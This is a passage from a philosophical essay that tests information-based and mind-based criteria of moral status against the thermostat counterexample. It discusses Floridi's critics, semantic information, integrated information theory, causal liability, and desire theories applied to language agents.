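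Someone who doesn't want to count rocks might therefore adopt the condition in the third row, but the thermostat would still be a counterexample. Edward Spence, a philosopher who shares some of Floridi's aims, has suggested an information ethics based on purposive or goal-directed behaviour instead of Floridi's metaphysics. In *Understanding Information Ethics*, a set of replies to critics, Floridi (2009) objects that this leaves out nearly the whole universe, and he asks what the purpose of the moon could be. A defender might extend the idea of purpose to a corpse, for instance by saying what the dead man would be doing if he were alive, but Floridi thinks such adjustments are ad hoc. The thermostat raises the opposite worry, that the test lets in too much, because a thermostat acts to reach a goal, at least as engineers use the word. Spence could answer that the goal belongs to the person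 who set it.

Brey says that on Floridi's theory people have an overridable duty to help lint to improve and flourish. This is absurd partly because nobody would know how to begin, or whether lint is better when it is fluffier, larger or cleaner. A defender could dismiss the example on the ground that nothing counts as an improvement in lint. That defence would fail for the thermostat, because its function provides a standard, and a technician knows what would improve it.

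Himma's nuclear weapons are a different case, because many people think there is a duty to destroy them. Floridi can agree. In the 2009 replies he says that people must, unfortunately, destroy a biological virus for the sake of everything else, and he could say the same about a warhead. But if destroying the warhead is unfortunate because it has a claim to exist, then an engineer who takes it apart overrides that claim and has something to regret on the warhead's behalf, which most people would deny.

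### Things that never existed and things nobody can break

Himma's other objection depends on his view that an information object is an abstract set of propositions. He admits that Floridi often writes as though Mary or a pawn were an information object. But the wooden pawn on Himma's chessboard occupies a particular square and is distinct from every other pawn, while a description of it has no location. So the pawn and its description are different things, and Himma thinks Floridi's definition picks out the description.

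If that is right, a thing need not exist to have an information object. Himma imagines a woman, Jane Roe, who died childless but might have had a son named John. A consistent set of propositions describes John's life, so he has an information object and would deserve some respect even though he never existed. Likewise, a thermostat model that was designed but never made would have the same claim to respect, as an information object, as an existing thermostat. Himma finds duties to nonexistent things even harder to believe in than duties to rocks.

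Floridi's conclusion in 2002 is about "all existing entities", which seems to exclude John Roe. But he also says in that paper that a thing is worthless only if it is logically impossible, like a round square, and John is possible. Nor can he simply require material existence, since he thinks that even intangible objects can have some moral value and cites UNESCO's protection of oral heritage. He could sensibly say that an epic which singers know by heart exists, while one that nobody has composed does not. But then the epic's worth would come from its existence, and the description of it would contribute nothing.

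Himma also argues that nobody can destroy an abstract set of propositions. When the passer-by crushes the thermostat, he changes which propositions about it are true but damages none of them. So if the information object is the set, nothing can set it back, and premise (2) is false of it. Floridi would then escape the thermostat objection, but only because his theory would no longer give anyone a reason to treat a thermostat one way rather than another. Himma makes a similar point about Mary's body. If someone dumps it in a river, the set of propositions describing her is undamaged whether or not she consented, so respect for the set cannot explain why her consent matters. He adds that if the number 2 had any interest, it would be in continuing to exist, and using it does it no good.

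Floridi has rejected this reading in replies to other critics. In 2008 he told Bernd Carsten Stahl that it was a damaging misunderstanding to think an informational entity is a description of something. A year later he praised another critic, John Barker, for seeing that Floridi means entities themselves, understood informationally, and not news, emails or encyclopaedia entries. On this account, a hammer can destroy an information object, and a thermostat that nobody built is not an entity.

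This clarification answers both of Himma's odd consequences and an apparent deep flaw in the theory. They now look more like objections to the wording of 2002, where Floridi called the real pawn a mental entity. But the clarification also restores premise (2), and with it the original argument. Himma had already considered the view that every physical thing deserves respect because it has an informational nature, and he says that Floridi still needs an argument to connect that nature with respect.

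### Respect until proven guilty

Floridi knew his theory would strike people as too inclusive. In 2002 he answered that the respect he has in mind is minimal and that stronger reasons can override it. Environmentalists respect animals and still accept culling, and none of them thinks there is a duty to feed wild carnivores a vegetarian diet. He also asked whether it is any easier to believe that no non-living thing has any intrinsic value. He wrote that people are fallible and that it may be better to include too much than to discriminate.

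In his replies of 2008 and 2009, Floridi turned this caution into the rule that a thing deserves respect by default, until somebody has "proven" it "guilty". Brey had quoted the environmental philosopher Baird Callicott, who said that people need good reasons to start valuing something as intrinsically valuable. Floridi thinks this demand for reasons makes sense for hatred but much less sense for love, and that respect is like love in this way.

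The comparison works only for respect that people are free to give. Someone who cherishes every pebble on a beach doesn't need to justify it. But premise (4) is about duties. Claiming that people owe a thermostat respect accuses the passer-by who crushed it of doing something wrong, so the presumption of innocence supports him at least as much as it supports the thermostat.

Floridi's reply to Spence puts the default in logical terms. Spence could find no reasons in favour of the value of everything that exists, and Floridi answers that his own reasons are reasons against denying it. He compares this with the rule of classical logic that lets one infer P from the falsehood of not-P. The rule is sound, but it requires a proof that not-P is false. In the same replies Floridi says that people "lack arguments against" the intrinsic value of everything. Lacking an argument for not-P doesn't refute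 it, just as lacking a good argument that the number of stars is odd doesn't show that the number is even.

Floridi also considers the complaint that duties to everything would ask too much of people. He replies that a good life may be very hard to lead, and that nobody objects to an account of what it takes to win an Olympic gold medal because it takes great effort. He suspects that the complaint comes from a Christian assumption that anyone must in principle be able to live a good life. The Greeks, he says, accepted that people of good will sometimes fail to do the right thing. He looks for a compromise in which people cannot avoid doing some evil but can still be good if they do more good than evil. This is a fair answer to someone who says that the duties are too heavy, but the thermostat critic's point is that nobody owes it to abandoned thermostats to leave them alone, even though that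 would take very little effort.

The 2009 replies do contain a positive reason for respecting everything, which Floridi calls the ontic trust ("ontic" means having to do with what exists). He models it on trusts in English law, in which a donor hands over assets to a trustee, who manages them for the benefit of someone else. In the ontic trust:

- the assets are the whole of reality, including every agent and patient;
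- the donors are all past and current generations of agents;
- the trustees are all agents now alive;
- the beneficiaries are all current and future individual agents and patients.

The agreement is entirely hypothetical, but Floridi says that all agents unavoidably sign it when they come into existence. It expresses the idea that each agent exists only because other things do, and so ought to care for the world and pass it on. A baby starts life as a beneficiary, becomes a trustee when she grows up, and is only a donor after her death. Floridi says that nothing is too humble to deserve some respect, "not even a rock on the moon".

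The trust model is attractive as an account of what one generation owes the next, but it gives less support to the claim that we owe duties to a thermostat. Suppose the assets of an ordinary trust include a house. The trustee has a duty to keep the roof in repair, but she owes it to the children who will live there, not to the roof. If the thermostat is only one of the assets, the duty to look after it is likewise indirect, like a tenant's duty not to smash the landlord's thermostat. Floridi gets a direct duty by also listing the thermostat among the beneficiaries. It belongs there only if it is a moral patient, which his critics deny.

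### Respect for the sake of persons

Brey accepts more of Floridi's theory than Himma does. He agrees that moral concern must extend beyond human beings, and he thinks Floridi has made a plausible case for including at least some inanimate objects. But Floridi observes that some people respect certain rocks and works of art, and then concludes that everything has intrinsic value. Brey objects that this wrongly assumes that whatever deserves respect must have intrinsic value, and that it generalises from a few kinds of thing to all of reality.

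Brey explains the first mistake by pointing to other kinds of value that can make respect appropriate. A flag has symbolic value, although it is only a piece of cloth and could lose its meaning. A hammer has instrumental value, and a gift from a lover has emotional value. If these things matter to someone else, treating them with care is a way of respecting that person, which is why children learn to respect other people's property. A rock may deserve respect as a gift of God or because future generations will enjoy it, and a painting may deserve respect because it stands for a school of art or a nation.

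Brey questions the generalisation by asking why all valuable things should share one feature. Living things, rocks and works of art might each have intrinsic value for a different reason. If so, the fact that a cathedral and an oak tree both deserve respect would not support the claim that lint does, even though all three are information objects.

Floridi answers the charge about respect and intrinsic value with an analogy. A driver who says her car won't start because the battery is flat has not said that every car that won't start has a flat battery. Likewise, Floridi claims that things deserve respect because they have intrinsic value, but denies ever having argued that whatever deserves respect must have intrinsic value.

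The analogy shows that Floridi has not committed a fallacy, but it also weakens his case. A car that won't start may have a flat battery or an empty tank, so the driver has to check. Similarly, Brey has offered another explanation of why people respect certain rocks and statues, so Floridi needs evidence that his own is correct. If he does not infer intrinsic value from the respect people show, then the geologists' and librarians' codes he cites provide little evidence of that value.

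Floridi answers the question of why a single feature should explain all value by denying that there is a single correct account. He says that several accounts can support one another and that a theory has to prove its worth in use. This is a reasonable defence of a method of describing things, but a less persuasive defence of a duty. An engineer may find an informational description of a thermostat very useful, but she cannot infer from its usefulness whether she may throw the thermostat away.

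Brey thinks Floridi could keep much of his theory if he based it on respect instead of intrinsic value. Inanimate things would then deserve respect because of what they actually or potentially mean to particular people or animals, or to humanity as a whole. Brey is willing to call such things moral patients because he thinks anything that deserves respect is one. They are not moral patients on Himma's definition, because the duties are owed to the people and animals who value them.

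Brey's proposal has plausible implications for thermostats. A thermostat that controls the heating in a hospital ward deserves careful treatment because the patients need it. One that a widow keeps because her husband installed it deserves care too, even if it no longer works. The one on the empty site matters to nobody and never will, so the passer-by may crush it. The boy at the dump is a harder case, because if nobody values the cars, Brey has to say that any fault lies in the boy's attitude, though that is a defensible reply. The word "potentially" also needs care, because almost anything might be useful to somebody one day, and Brey suggests that perhaps everything has enough value of this kind to deserve minimal respect. Even then, the duties would be to persons or animals, and premise (4) would still be true.

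Floridi complains that Brey's proposal would set ethics back several decades, to a conservative, Western outlook centred on human beings. This is not quite fair, because Brey does allow for animals. As an example of people doing the right thing for the wrong reason, Floridi says that the death penalty is losing support in the United States largely because executions cost more than life imprisonment. An opponent of executions will welcome the change but still think that the argument about money misses the main point. If thermostats really had moral status, Brey's reasons for looking after them would miss the main point in the same way. But the example supports Floridi's case only for readers who already believe that thermostats have moral status.

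### How much intuition can prove

Premise (4) has little support except that nearly everyone believes it, which Floridi considers a very weak reason to accept it. He argues that what people value is a matter for sociology, and that many people in the past wrongly saw no intrinsic value in slaves, women, foreigners or Jews, however natural that opinion felt to them. He adds that the critics have considered only some people's views, since many Buddhist, Hindu, Taoist and Shinto cultures find value in non-sentient things. In the 2002 paper he quotes the historian Lynn White, who wrote in the 1960s that almost all Americans would see no sense in asking whether people have duties to rocks. White attributed this to the lasting influence of Christianity.

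Himma defends the use of intuitions by arguing that there is nowhere else to start. He says that any argument, even in mathematics, needs premises and can persuade only people who already find them plausible. He also knows that a premise can feel certain and be false. His example is Euclid's parallel postulate, which conflicts with Einstein's theory of relativity even though most people can hardly imagine it being wrong about physical space. He concedes that his own judgement about rocks may be mistaken too.

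The past errors that Floridi lists show that a widely shared intuition can be wrong, but not that every intuition which excludes something is equally doubtful. People corrected those errors by relying on other intuitions that they held more firmly, and on facts they had ignored or denied. Slaveholders already believed that it was wrong to sell a person's children or to flog someone for wanting to leave, so long as the victim was one of their own. They had only to admit that their slaves loved their children and wanted to be free, which the slaves could tell them. In the case of animals, the firmer intuition was the common belief that cruelty is wrong.

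Nobody has found a conviction of that kind from which duties to thermostats would follow. Floridi's best candidates are the respect people feel for a corpse and their disapproval of the boy at the dump, and both have other explanations. The traditions he mentions also support his view less than they seem to. Someone who bows to a rock because she believes a spirit lives in it does not respect it as an information object, and she might lose interest if she came to think the spirit had left.

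Premise (4) is therefore reasonable, and at present more credible than premise (1) read broadly. But an intuition is more reliable when a reason supports it than when it merely feels obvious, since people can feel just as sure about something that is only unfamiliar. Singer gives such a reason when he says that a stone has no interests because it cannot suffer. A critic who says the same about the thermostat has to hold that interests require some capacity for feeling. Paul Taylor denied this, because he thought a plant has a good of its own although it feels nothing.

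## The view that only some information-using systems count

A defender of an information-based criterion can reject Floridi's view that even rocks and lint have some moral status. She can agree that nobody owes a thermostat anything and conclude that a moral patient needs a kind of informational organisation that a thermostat lacks, but she then has to say which kind.

A defender of this view can borrow from several existing measures. Most were developed for other purposes, such as finding out when a signal means something to an organism, which physical systems are conscious, or which machines are agents. So each measure needs a further premise to support any conclusion about moral status. Even if a measure correctly identified every system for which information has meaning, people would owe something to all those systems only if having meaningful information makes a thing a moral patient,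 and the measure gives no reason to believe that it does.

Defenders of this view must also avoid ad hoc restrictions. Adding "and is not a thermostat" to a criterion escapes the objection, but the only reason to add it is to remove the counterexample. A better restriction would rest on a reason that could persuade someone who had never thought about thermostats, and its defenders would accept its implications for other things.

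### Information that helps a thing survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, try to measure meaning, which Shannon set aside. Economists and others often do this by assigning a goal to a system and counting the information that helps it reach the goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that such information has meaning for the scientist who assigned the goal, rather than for the system. A thermostat's goal, for example, is a set point chosen by whoever turned the dial.

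One proposal defines semantic information in terms of a goal that no outsider has to assign, namely continued existence. A system's semantic information is then the part of its correlation with its surroundings that it needs to continue existing. The test is to break the correlation and see whether the system lasts as well as before.

1. Choose a system, its surroundings and a period of time.
2. Choose a viability function, V, which measures how well the system exists at the end of the period. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of the entropy of the system's states, partly because only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium. One can also use the probability that the system is still in working order.
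3. Let the system run, and calculate V.
4. Run it again after scrambling the correlation, so that the system's state has nothing to do with its surroundings. In symbols, p(x)p(y) replaces the joint distribution p(x, y).
5. Calculate ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled).

ΔV measures how much the information helps. To find out how many bits matter, one scrambles as much of the correlation as possible without changing V. The mutual information that remains is the amount of semantic information. In one of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's examples, an agent in the middle of a row of five locations knows exactly where some food is, which gives it log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. The agent can eat the food at once if it is in any of the three middle locations, so it loses nothing by confusing those three. It needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in between, which takes about 1.37 bits.

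Kolchinsky and Wolpert do not discuss thermostats, but their method is easy to apply to one. Suppose a thermostat takes one reading each evening, and the heating then stays on or off until morning. If half of all rooms are cold, a perfect thermostat shares 1 bit of information with its room. To scramble the correlation, suppose each thermostat instead gets the reading from another house chosen at random. Some cold rooms will go unheated, but if we ignore rare faults, a thermostat survives the night with probability 1 either way. Scrambling the whole bit does not reduce its chance of survival, so the thermostat has no semantic information.

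Suppose a cell has food on its left or its right, with equal probability. It senses which side the food is on and swims there, and it will die if it doesn't eat by morning. With this information intact, the cell survives with probability 1. If the information is scrambled, the cell swims to the correct side only half the time, so its chance of survival falls to 0.5. The cell has 1 bit of semantic information.

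So far the measure gives the result the defender wants. But if someone hangs the thermostat in a mountain cabin, frost will crack it on any cold night when the heating is off. Half the nights are cold, and with scrambled readings the heating is off on half of those, so the thermostat's chance of surviving the night falls to 0.75.

| System | Bits shared with surroundings | Chance of survival, information intact | Chance of survival, information scrambled | ΔV | Semantic information (bits) |
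|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat in an ordinary house | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Food-seeking cell | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Thermostat in the cabin | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Thermostat in the cabin, wired backwards | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1 |

The bottom row shows an advantage over mutual information, which is the same however the thermostat is wired. Here ΔV is negative because the backwards thermostat turns off the heating when it needs heat. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give a similar example of a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. The bit count for the thermostat is still 1, though, because it includes information that harms survival as well as information that helps it. A defender who wants only helpful information to count should therefore also require ΔV to be positive.

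The cabin thermostat is a problem for a defender of this view. It is the same device as the one in the house, and it is hard to believe that moving it to a mountain cabin could make it a moral patient. A thermostat's survival can also depend on its information without any risk of frost. People throw away thermostats that stop working, so over twenty years one with random readings is likely to end up in a bin. The defender could insist on a shorter period, but she would need a reason. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave the choice to the researcher, and the more objective method they suggest is to look for the period and boundaries that maximise semantic information, which would favour the twenty years.

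The examples offered for the measure are more encouraging, because they separate birds from storms for a reason unrelated to thermostats. A rock crumbles at the same rate in any field. A hurricane draws its energy from the difference between warm sea and cold air, so if it were moved to another warm sea, it would be in much the same condition an hour later. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter could not find its stores in an unfamiliar forest and would be more likely to die.

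A criterion that makes every system with semantic information a moral patient also counts bacteria. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024) describes a simulated bacterium that follows chemical traces towards food, with ten levels of sensing. The five levels just below the best hardly reduced its viability, but the four lowest reduced it a great deal. Some of what a bacterium can sense is therefore useless to it, and the rest keeps it alive. On this criterion, people owe something to bacteria, including those they wash off their hands. Taylor, who thought that all living things deserve respect, would accept this, but someone who adopted the measure to exclude thermostats may not have expected it.

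Some nonliving systems are also candidates. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) applied the measure to simulated foragers, after it had previously been applied only to synthetic cells. *The Physics of Life* (2025) describes such cells as promising for studying semantic information because researchers can program them to change when they receive a chemical signal. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) applies the framework to a model planet whose daisies help to regulate its temperature. If the daisies die when the planet becomes too hot or too cold, the planet is rather like a thermostat that keeps working only if it keeps the temperature within a certain range, and a defender of the view has to decide whether anyone could have moral obligations to it.

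The defender also needs to explain why survival should matter for a thing's own sake. Kolchinsky and Wolpert intend viability to make sense for any physical system, including a rock or a galaxy, so bacteria are not special merely because their viability rises and falls. She must say that using information to preserve oneself is what counts. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a high level of semantic information is necessary for being alive, though perhaps not sufficient, and they offer it as a possible definition of agency. Neither suggestion explains why people should care about a thing that preserves itself in this way and not about one that merely lasts.

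### Integrated information

Integrated information theory is the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness. A defender could combine it with the premise that every conscious thing is a moral patient.

Tononi imagines a person and a photodiode, a simple light sensor, in the same dark room. The photodiode rules out one alternative, that the room is light. The person's experience of darkness rules out an enormous number, including everything else she might have seen. A camera with a million photodiodes can also distinguish a vast number of scenes, but each photodiode works separately, so if an engineer cut the sensor in half, each half would work as before. According to the theory, consciousness requires information that belongs to a system as a whole, and Φ (phi) measures the amount of that information.

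In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, set out a simple version of the calculation. Divide the system into two parts, A and B. Choose A's state at random while holding B's fixed, and work out the entropy of B's next state. This is the effective information from A to B, or EI(A→B). Do the same in the other direction and add the results:

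Φ(A,B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A).

A system's Φ is the value at its weakest division, where the parts affect each other least, with an adjustment for parts of unequal size.

An ordinary thermostat has two parts that matter, the sensor and the switch. If the sensor's state is random, the switch is equally likely to open or close, which gives 1 bit. If the switch's state is random and the room stays the same, the sensor doesn't change, which gives 0 bits. The total is 1 bit, so on this version the thermostat has some integrated information. Aaronson reports that Tononi accepts that thermostats and photodiodes are therefore very slightly conscious.

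Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, say that some very simple systems may be conscious but that feed-forward networks, in which influence runs only one way, are not. In later versions of integrated information theory, Φ depends on the weakest link in a single direction rather than on the sum of both directions. An ordinary thermostat by itself has no link from the switch back to the sensor, so its Φ is zero on these versions.

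This result is fragile. The switch affects the sensor through the heater and the air, so although the thermostat alone is feed-forward, the thermostat, heater and room together form a loop. Many older thermostats also contain a small resistor that warms the coil while the heating is on, so that the switch opens slightly early and the room doesn't overheat. In those models, the switch and the coil affect each other inside the case. If the theory implies that a plain thermostat has no experience but one with a resistor has a trace of it, it hasn't excluded thermostats for any reason a critic would recognise.

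The more serious difficulty concerns other simple systems. Aaronson describes one that holds a list of n numbers, each from 0 to p − 1 (p is a prime), and repeatedly replaces every number with a weighted sum of the whole list. He chooses the weights so that large groups of numbers always depend heavily on each other. The result is

Φ = (n/2) log₂ p,

which is half of all the information the system can hold. With n at about 10¹⁴, he calculates, Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. Yet the system only multiplies and adds, much as a CD player does when it corrects errors caused by scratches.

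Tononi accepted this consequence instead of adjusting the theory. According to Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he replied that even a flat grid of XOR gates would be conscious. (An XOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match.) Aaronson notes that the Φ of such a grid grows roughly as the square root of the number of gates, while the Φ of a single line of gates stays tiny however long it is. Splitting a line in half requires cutting only one connection, while splitting a square grid of a million gates in half requires cutting about a thousand. The theory therefore implies that the grid is conscious and the line is not, although neither does anything that people would call thinking.

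Pautz (2015), in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, points out that because the theory treats Φ as the amount of consciousness, a simple grid with ten times the Φ of a person's brain would have ten times as much consciousness as the person. This is a much bigger problem for a criterion of moral status than a slightly conscious thermostat would be. A defender might accept a very weak duty to a thermostat, but if more consciousness brings stronger duties, people could owe more to a grid than to each other.

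*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) presents the current version of the theory, which starts from claims about experience rather than from examples of conscious systems. According to the theory, every experience exists for the one who has it, is specific, unified and structured, and has definite limits. The theory then requires the physical basis of consciousness to have matching properties, described in terms of the system's power to affect itself. A thermostat whose switch does not influence its sensor appears to fail the unity requirement. The grid is a harder case because none of these five properties requires intelligence or useful behaviour.

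Experiments on the theory have had mixed results. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, in which supporters of rival theories had agreed on predictions in advance, reported findings that fitted some of the theory's predictions about human brains but went against its prediction that regions at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as an experience lasts. Even complete success would provide little evidence about thermostats, because such experiments rely on people reporting what they see, which a grid cannot do. Aaronson (2019) points out in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* that nobody has an independent consciousness meter to check any theory's conclusions.

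Upgrading the thermostat's software would not strengthen its claim to moral status either. *Integrated information theory* (2026), a review, stresses that the theory does not regard consciousness as an algorithm, even though researchers use one to calculate Φ. Tononi and Koch conclude that a digital computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience almost nothing. An information-based criterion built on this theory would therefore mostly disregard how sophisticated a system's information processing is.

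### Causal liability

Khadangi (2026) discusses thermostats directly in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*. Khadangi argues that a physical process must inherit the consequences of its own "discriminations", the points at which it settles one way rather than another, to be a possible subject of experience. A process does so if it meets four conditions.

- *Constitutive causal continuity*: its later states come from its earlier ones through an unbroken physical chain.
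- *Endogenous partition*: the process itself settles between the alternatives, even if something outside triggers it.
- *Recursive self-consequence*: how it settles changes the conditions under which it will settle something later.
- *Non-delegable inheritance*: the consequences stay within its own history, and no copy can take them over.

Khadangi writes the test as L(P) = C(P) ∧ E(P) ∧ R(P) ∧ N(P), where ∧ means "and", so a process P must meet all four conditions to pass. Khadangi's more modest claim is that the test identifies candidates for consciousness. Khadangi also conjectures, more boldly, that passing it is necessary and sufficient for a minimal kind of experience.

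An experiment with language models shows how strict the fourth condition is. In 12 trials, Khadangi saved the state of a running model, ended the process and started a new one from that state. The new process reproduced the original computation exactly. Khadangi still counts it as a different candidate, because the physical chain broke when the first process ended.

A thermostat changes the temperature it will later detect, but Khadangi says this isn't enough. Its switching need not remake the organisation that produces its later switching, and one could replace it with an equivalent unit without interrupting any history the device has built up.

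Khadangi's conditions, as written, may not exclude the thermostat so easily. Many thermostats switch on and off at slightly different temperatures, so what the device does at 20 °C depends on what it did before. A small spark also wears the contacts each time they open, which affects how they work later. Khadangi allows even short-lived changes to satisfy the third condition. It also should not matter that an equivalent unit could take over, because Khadangi says that an unused backup does not stop something from being a subject, and that only an actual replacement breaks the history. Khadangi could reply that the person who turns the dial, rather than the thermostat, settles the alternatives. That is plausible for the choice of temperature, but the coil still has to open or close the switch, and the second condition allows an outside trigger.

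Khadangi admits that bacteria are a harder case. If a bacterium meets all four conditions, the bolder claim implies that it has some minimal experience. Requiring that systems be sufficiently complex could avoid this implication. Khadangi refuses to add that requirement without independent evidence that complexity matters, reasoning that a theory open to unfamiliar materials should not treat unfamiliar simplicity as a sign that experience is absent.

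The same attitude leads Khadangi to accept that one organism might contain several subjects. Suppose two regions of an animal's body each meet the conditions, and would still do so if a surgeon cut every connection between the regions. Khadangi counts them as two candidates, and on the bolder claim each has its own experience. Khadangi adds that finding many such regions where all the other evidence pointed to one subject would cast doubt on the claim. If a defender turns this into a criterion of moral status, a vet treating one dog might have duties to several subjects within it.

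### Systems that change their own rules

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) sort systems by how they transform their input. Let I be the input at a given time, R the response and ε random noise.

| Class | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| I | R = αI + ε | The system passes on its input, perhaps stronger or weaker, and remembers nothing |
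| II | R = T[I] + ε | The system reshapes its input by a fixed rule T, and past inputs can affect the response |
| III | Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ, with Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ) | The system's own responses change the rule that it will apply next |

They propose that only Class III systems can be agents, and they put the thermostat in Class I.

The thermostat probably doesn't belong in Class I. In a Class I system, one can work back from the output to the input. An observer who sees a closed switch can infer that the room is colder than the set point but not how cold it is, so the exact temperature can't be recovered. Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" under Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" under Class II, although "bang-bang" is just an engineering term for on/off control. In their simulation, the "thermostatic switch" turns on and off at regular intervals whatever the input is,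 which makes it a timer. They also treat hysteresis, in which a system's response depends on its recent states, as a sign of memory, and a thermostat that switches on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C has hysteresis.

The mistake doesn't affect their main conclusion, since a Class II thermostat still falls short of Class III. But a slightly better thermostat would reach Class III. If the room kept overshooting the set temperature, this thermostat would adjust its rule to switch off earlier. Its past responses would then change its rule, as the third row requires. Kagan and colleagues give an even simpler example of a Class III system, an electrical component that adjusts its sensitivity according to slow averages of its recent activity. If Class III were sufficient for moral status, people would have duties to that component.

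Kagan and colleagues describe Class III processing as necessary for agency, and as probably necessary for the capacities that give a being moral status. They don't claim that it is sufficient for moral status, and they think that a system would also have to be conscious. Since they claim only a necessary condition, the thermostat objection can't refute their view. For the same reason, the view offers limited help to someone who wants informational organisation to make a thing a moral patient. She could use it to rule out a plain thermostat, but never to establish that something is a moral patient.

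### Whether the restrictions are ad hoc

Kagan and colleagues come closest to designing a restriction just to exclude the counterexample. Before introducing the three classes, they observe that some accounts of agency would count a sophisticated thermostat as an agent, which most people would reject. But they also have a reason, independent of the thermostat, for looking inside a system. Two systems can behave alike while working very differently, so behaviour alone can mislead people about which of them is an agent.

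It is sometimes reasonable to adjust a theory to fit a clear case. Aaronson imagines someone who invents a thermometer that shows boiling water to be colder than ice. People would repair the thermometer, because part of what they mean by heat is whatever boiling water has more of than ice. He thinks a theory of consciousness must likewise get clear cases such as people and rocks right before anyone trusts it about fish. The same goes for moral status, so a defender of this view may reject a criterion because it counts thermostats. She goes wrong only if she then adds a condition that explains nothing except why thermostats don't count.

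By that standard Tononi's theory is not ad hoc, since he derives it from features of experience and accepts that the grid is conscious. Aaronson objects that Tononi uses clear cases selectively. Tononi cites as support for the theory its implication that the cerebellum is not conscious. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cortex, yet surgeons can remove it with little effect on a patient's consciousness. But the cerebellum might have its own experience that the patient knows nothing about. Tononi sets this possibility aside because it seems implausible, and Aaronson replies that a conscious grid is at least as implausible. Someone who trusts common sense about the cerebellum should also let common sense count against the claim that the grid is conscious.

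Kolchinsky and Wolpert have the best independent reason for their restriction, because they wanted to find information that matters to the system itself rather than to an observer. A defender could weaken that advantage by adding a condition to exclude the cabin thermostat, such as requiring that a system repair itself or make its own parts. A bacterium would still pass. There may be a good case for such a condition, but the wish to exclude the cabin thermostat is not a good reason to adopt it.

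Even if there is a good independent reason for restricting which information-using systems count, that reason may not show why those systems matter morally. Someone can agree with Kolchinsky and Wolpert about what makes information meaningful and still see nothing wrong with rinsing bacteria down the sink. Consciousness is a more promising basis for duties, because many people already believe that it matters whether a thing can experience what happens to it. If Tononi is right that consciousness depends on integrated information, a criterion based on Φ, his measure of it, would pick out the right things. But the reason to care about them would be that they are conscious, and a person could accept that reason without holding any view about information.

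## The view that only beings with minds count

Many philosophers say that we owe a thermostat nothing because it has no mind. They can allow that minds depend on informational organisation, but they think this organisation matters morally only where it amounts to a mind. They disagree about what a mind must include. Some think desires are enough, others require flexible thought, and many hold that a moral patient must be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that patient.

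Most people who hold this view connect minds with moral status through welfare, which is how well or badly things go for someone. A being that has a welfare is called a welfare subject. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not pain. Desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that people get what they want. Objective list theorists add goods such as knowledge and friendship, which they think benefit a person whether or not she wants them. A thermostat presumably feels no pleasure and has no friendships, so the best argument that it has a welfare would be that it wants something.

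### Wanting 20 degrees

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that a being can have a welfare without being conscious. In their view, anything that can possess a good that makes lives go better, such as a satisfied desire, can have a welfare without meeting any further condition. Their main examples are language agents, programs that add a memory and a planning routine to a language model. One agent lived in the simulated town of Smallville, and its initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them all and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that on most theories of desire the agent wanted to hold the party.

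The philosopher Robert Stalnaker offers one popular theory of belief and desire. To desire something, he says, is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the belief were true.

A thermostat set to 20 °C seems to fit. When its coil registers cold, it turns on the heating, which would bring the room to 20 °C if the room really were cold. If someone holds an ice pack against the thermostat in a room at 24 °C, the heating comes on and the room gets hotter. A being that wanted 20 °C and falsely believed the room was cold would do the same, since its action would have worked if its belief had been true.

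The desire theory then seems to lead to a surprising conclusion:

1. Satisfying a being's desire is good for that being.
2. A thermostat set to 20 °C desires that the room be at 20 °C.
3. So a room at 20 °C is good for the thermostat, which is therefore a welfare subject.
4. Every welfare subject is a moral patient.
5. So the thermostat is a moral patient.

If this is right, leaving the windows open in winter can wrong a thermostat. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't discuss thermostats, but their discussion of other doubtful cases suggests several replies.

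One reply draws on Dennett's view that a thing has beliefs and desires only if describing it that way explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or a piece of equipment. The reply was made about thermometers, but it applies to thermostats too. An engineer who knows the wiring can predict every click, including what will happen when the contacts are dirty, and she learns nothing more if told that the thermostat wants the room at 20 °C. But a perfect physiologist might be able to predict a mouse's movements in the same way. Dennett would answer that the physiologist would miss a real pattern in what the mouse does. That is plausible, but anyone who gives this answer has to say what the pattern is and why the thermostat lacks it.

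Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest that a thing has no mind if the explanation of each of its actions depends on someone else's thoughts about that action. A marionette can behave in very complicated ways, but only because the puppeteer intends each movement. They think companies are similar. If Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer has to file the papers, and she does so because of what she believes about Microsoft's action. This condition doesn't exclude the thermostat, because although somebody chose 20 °C, nobody has to be thinking about the switch when it closes.

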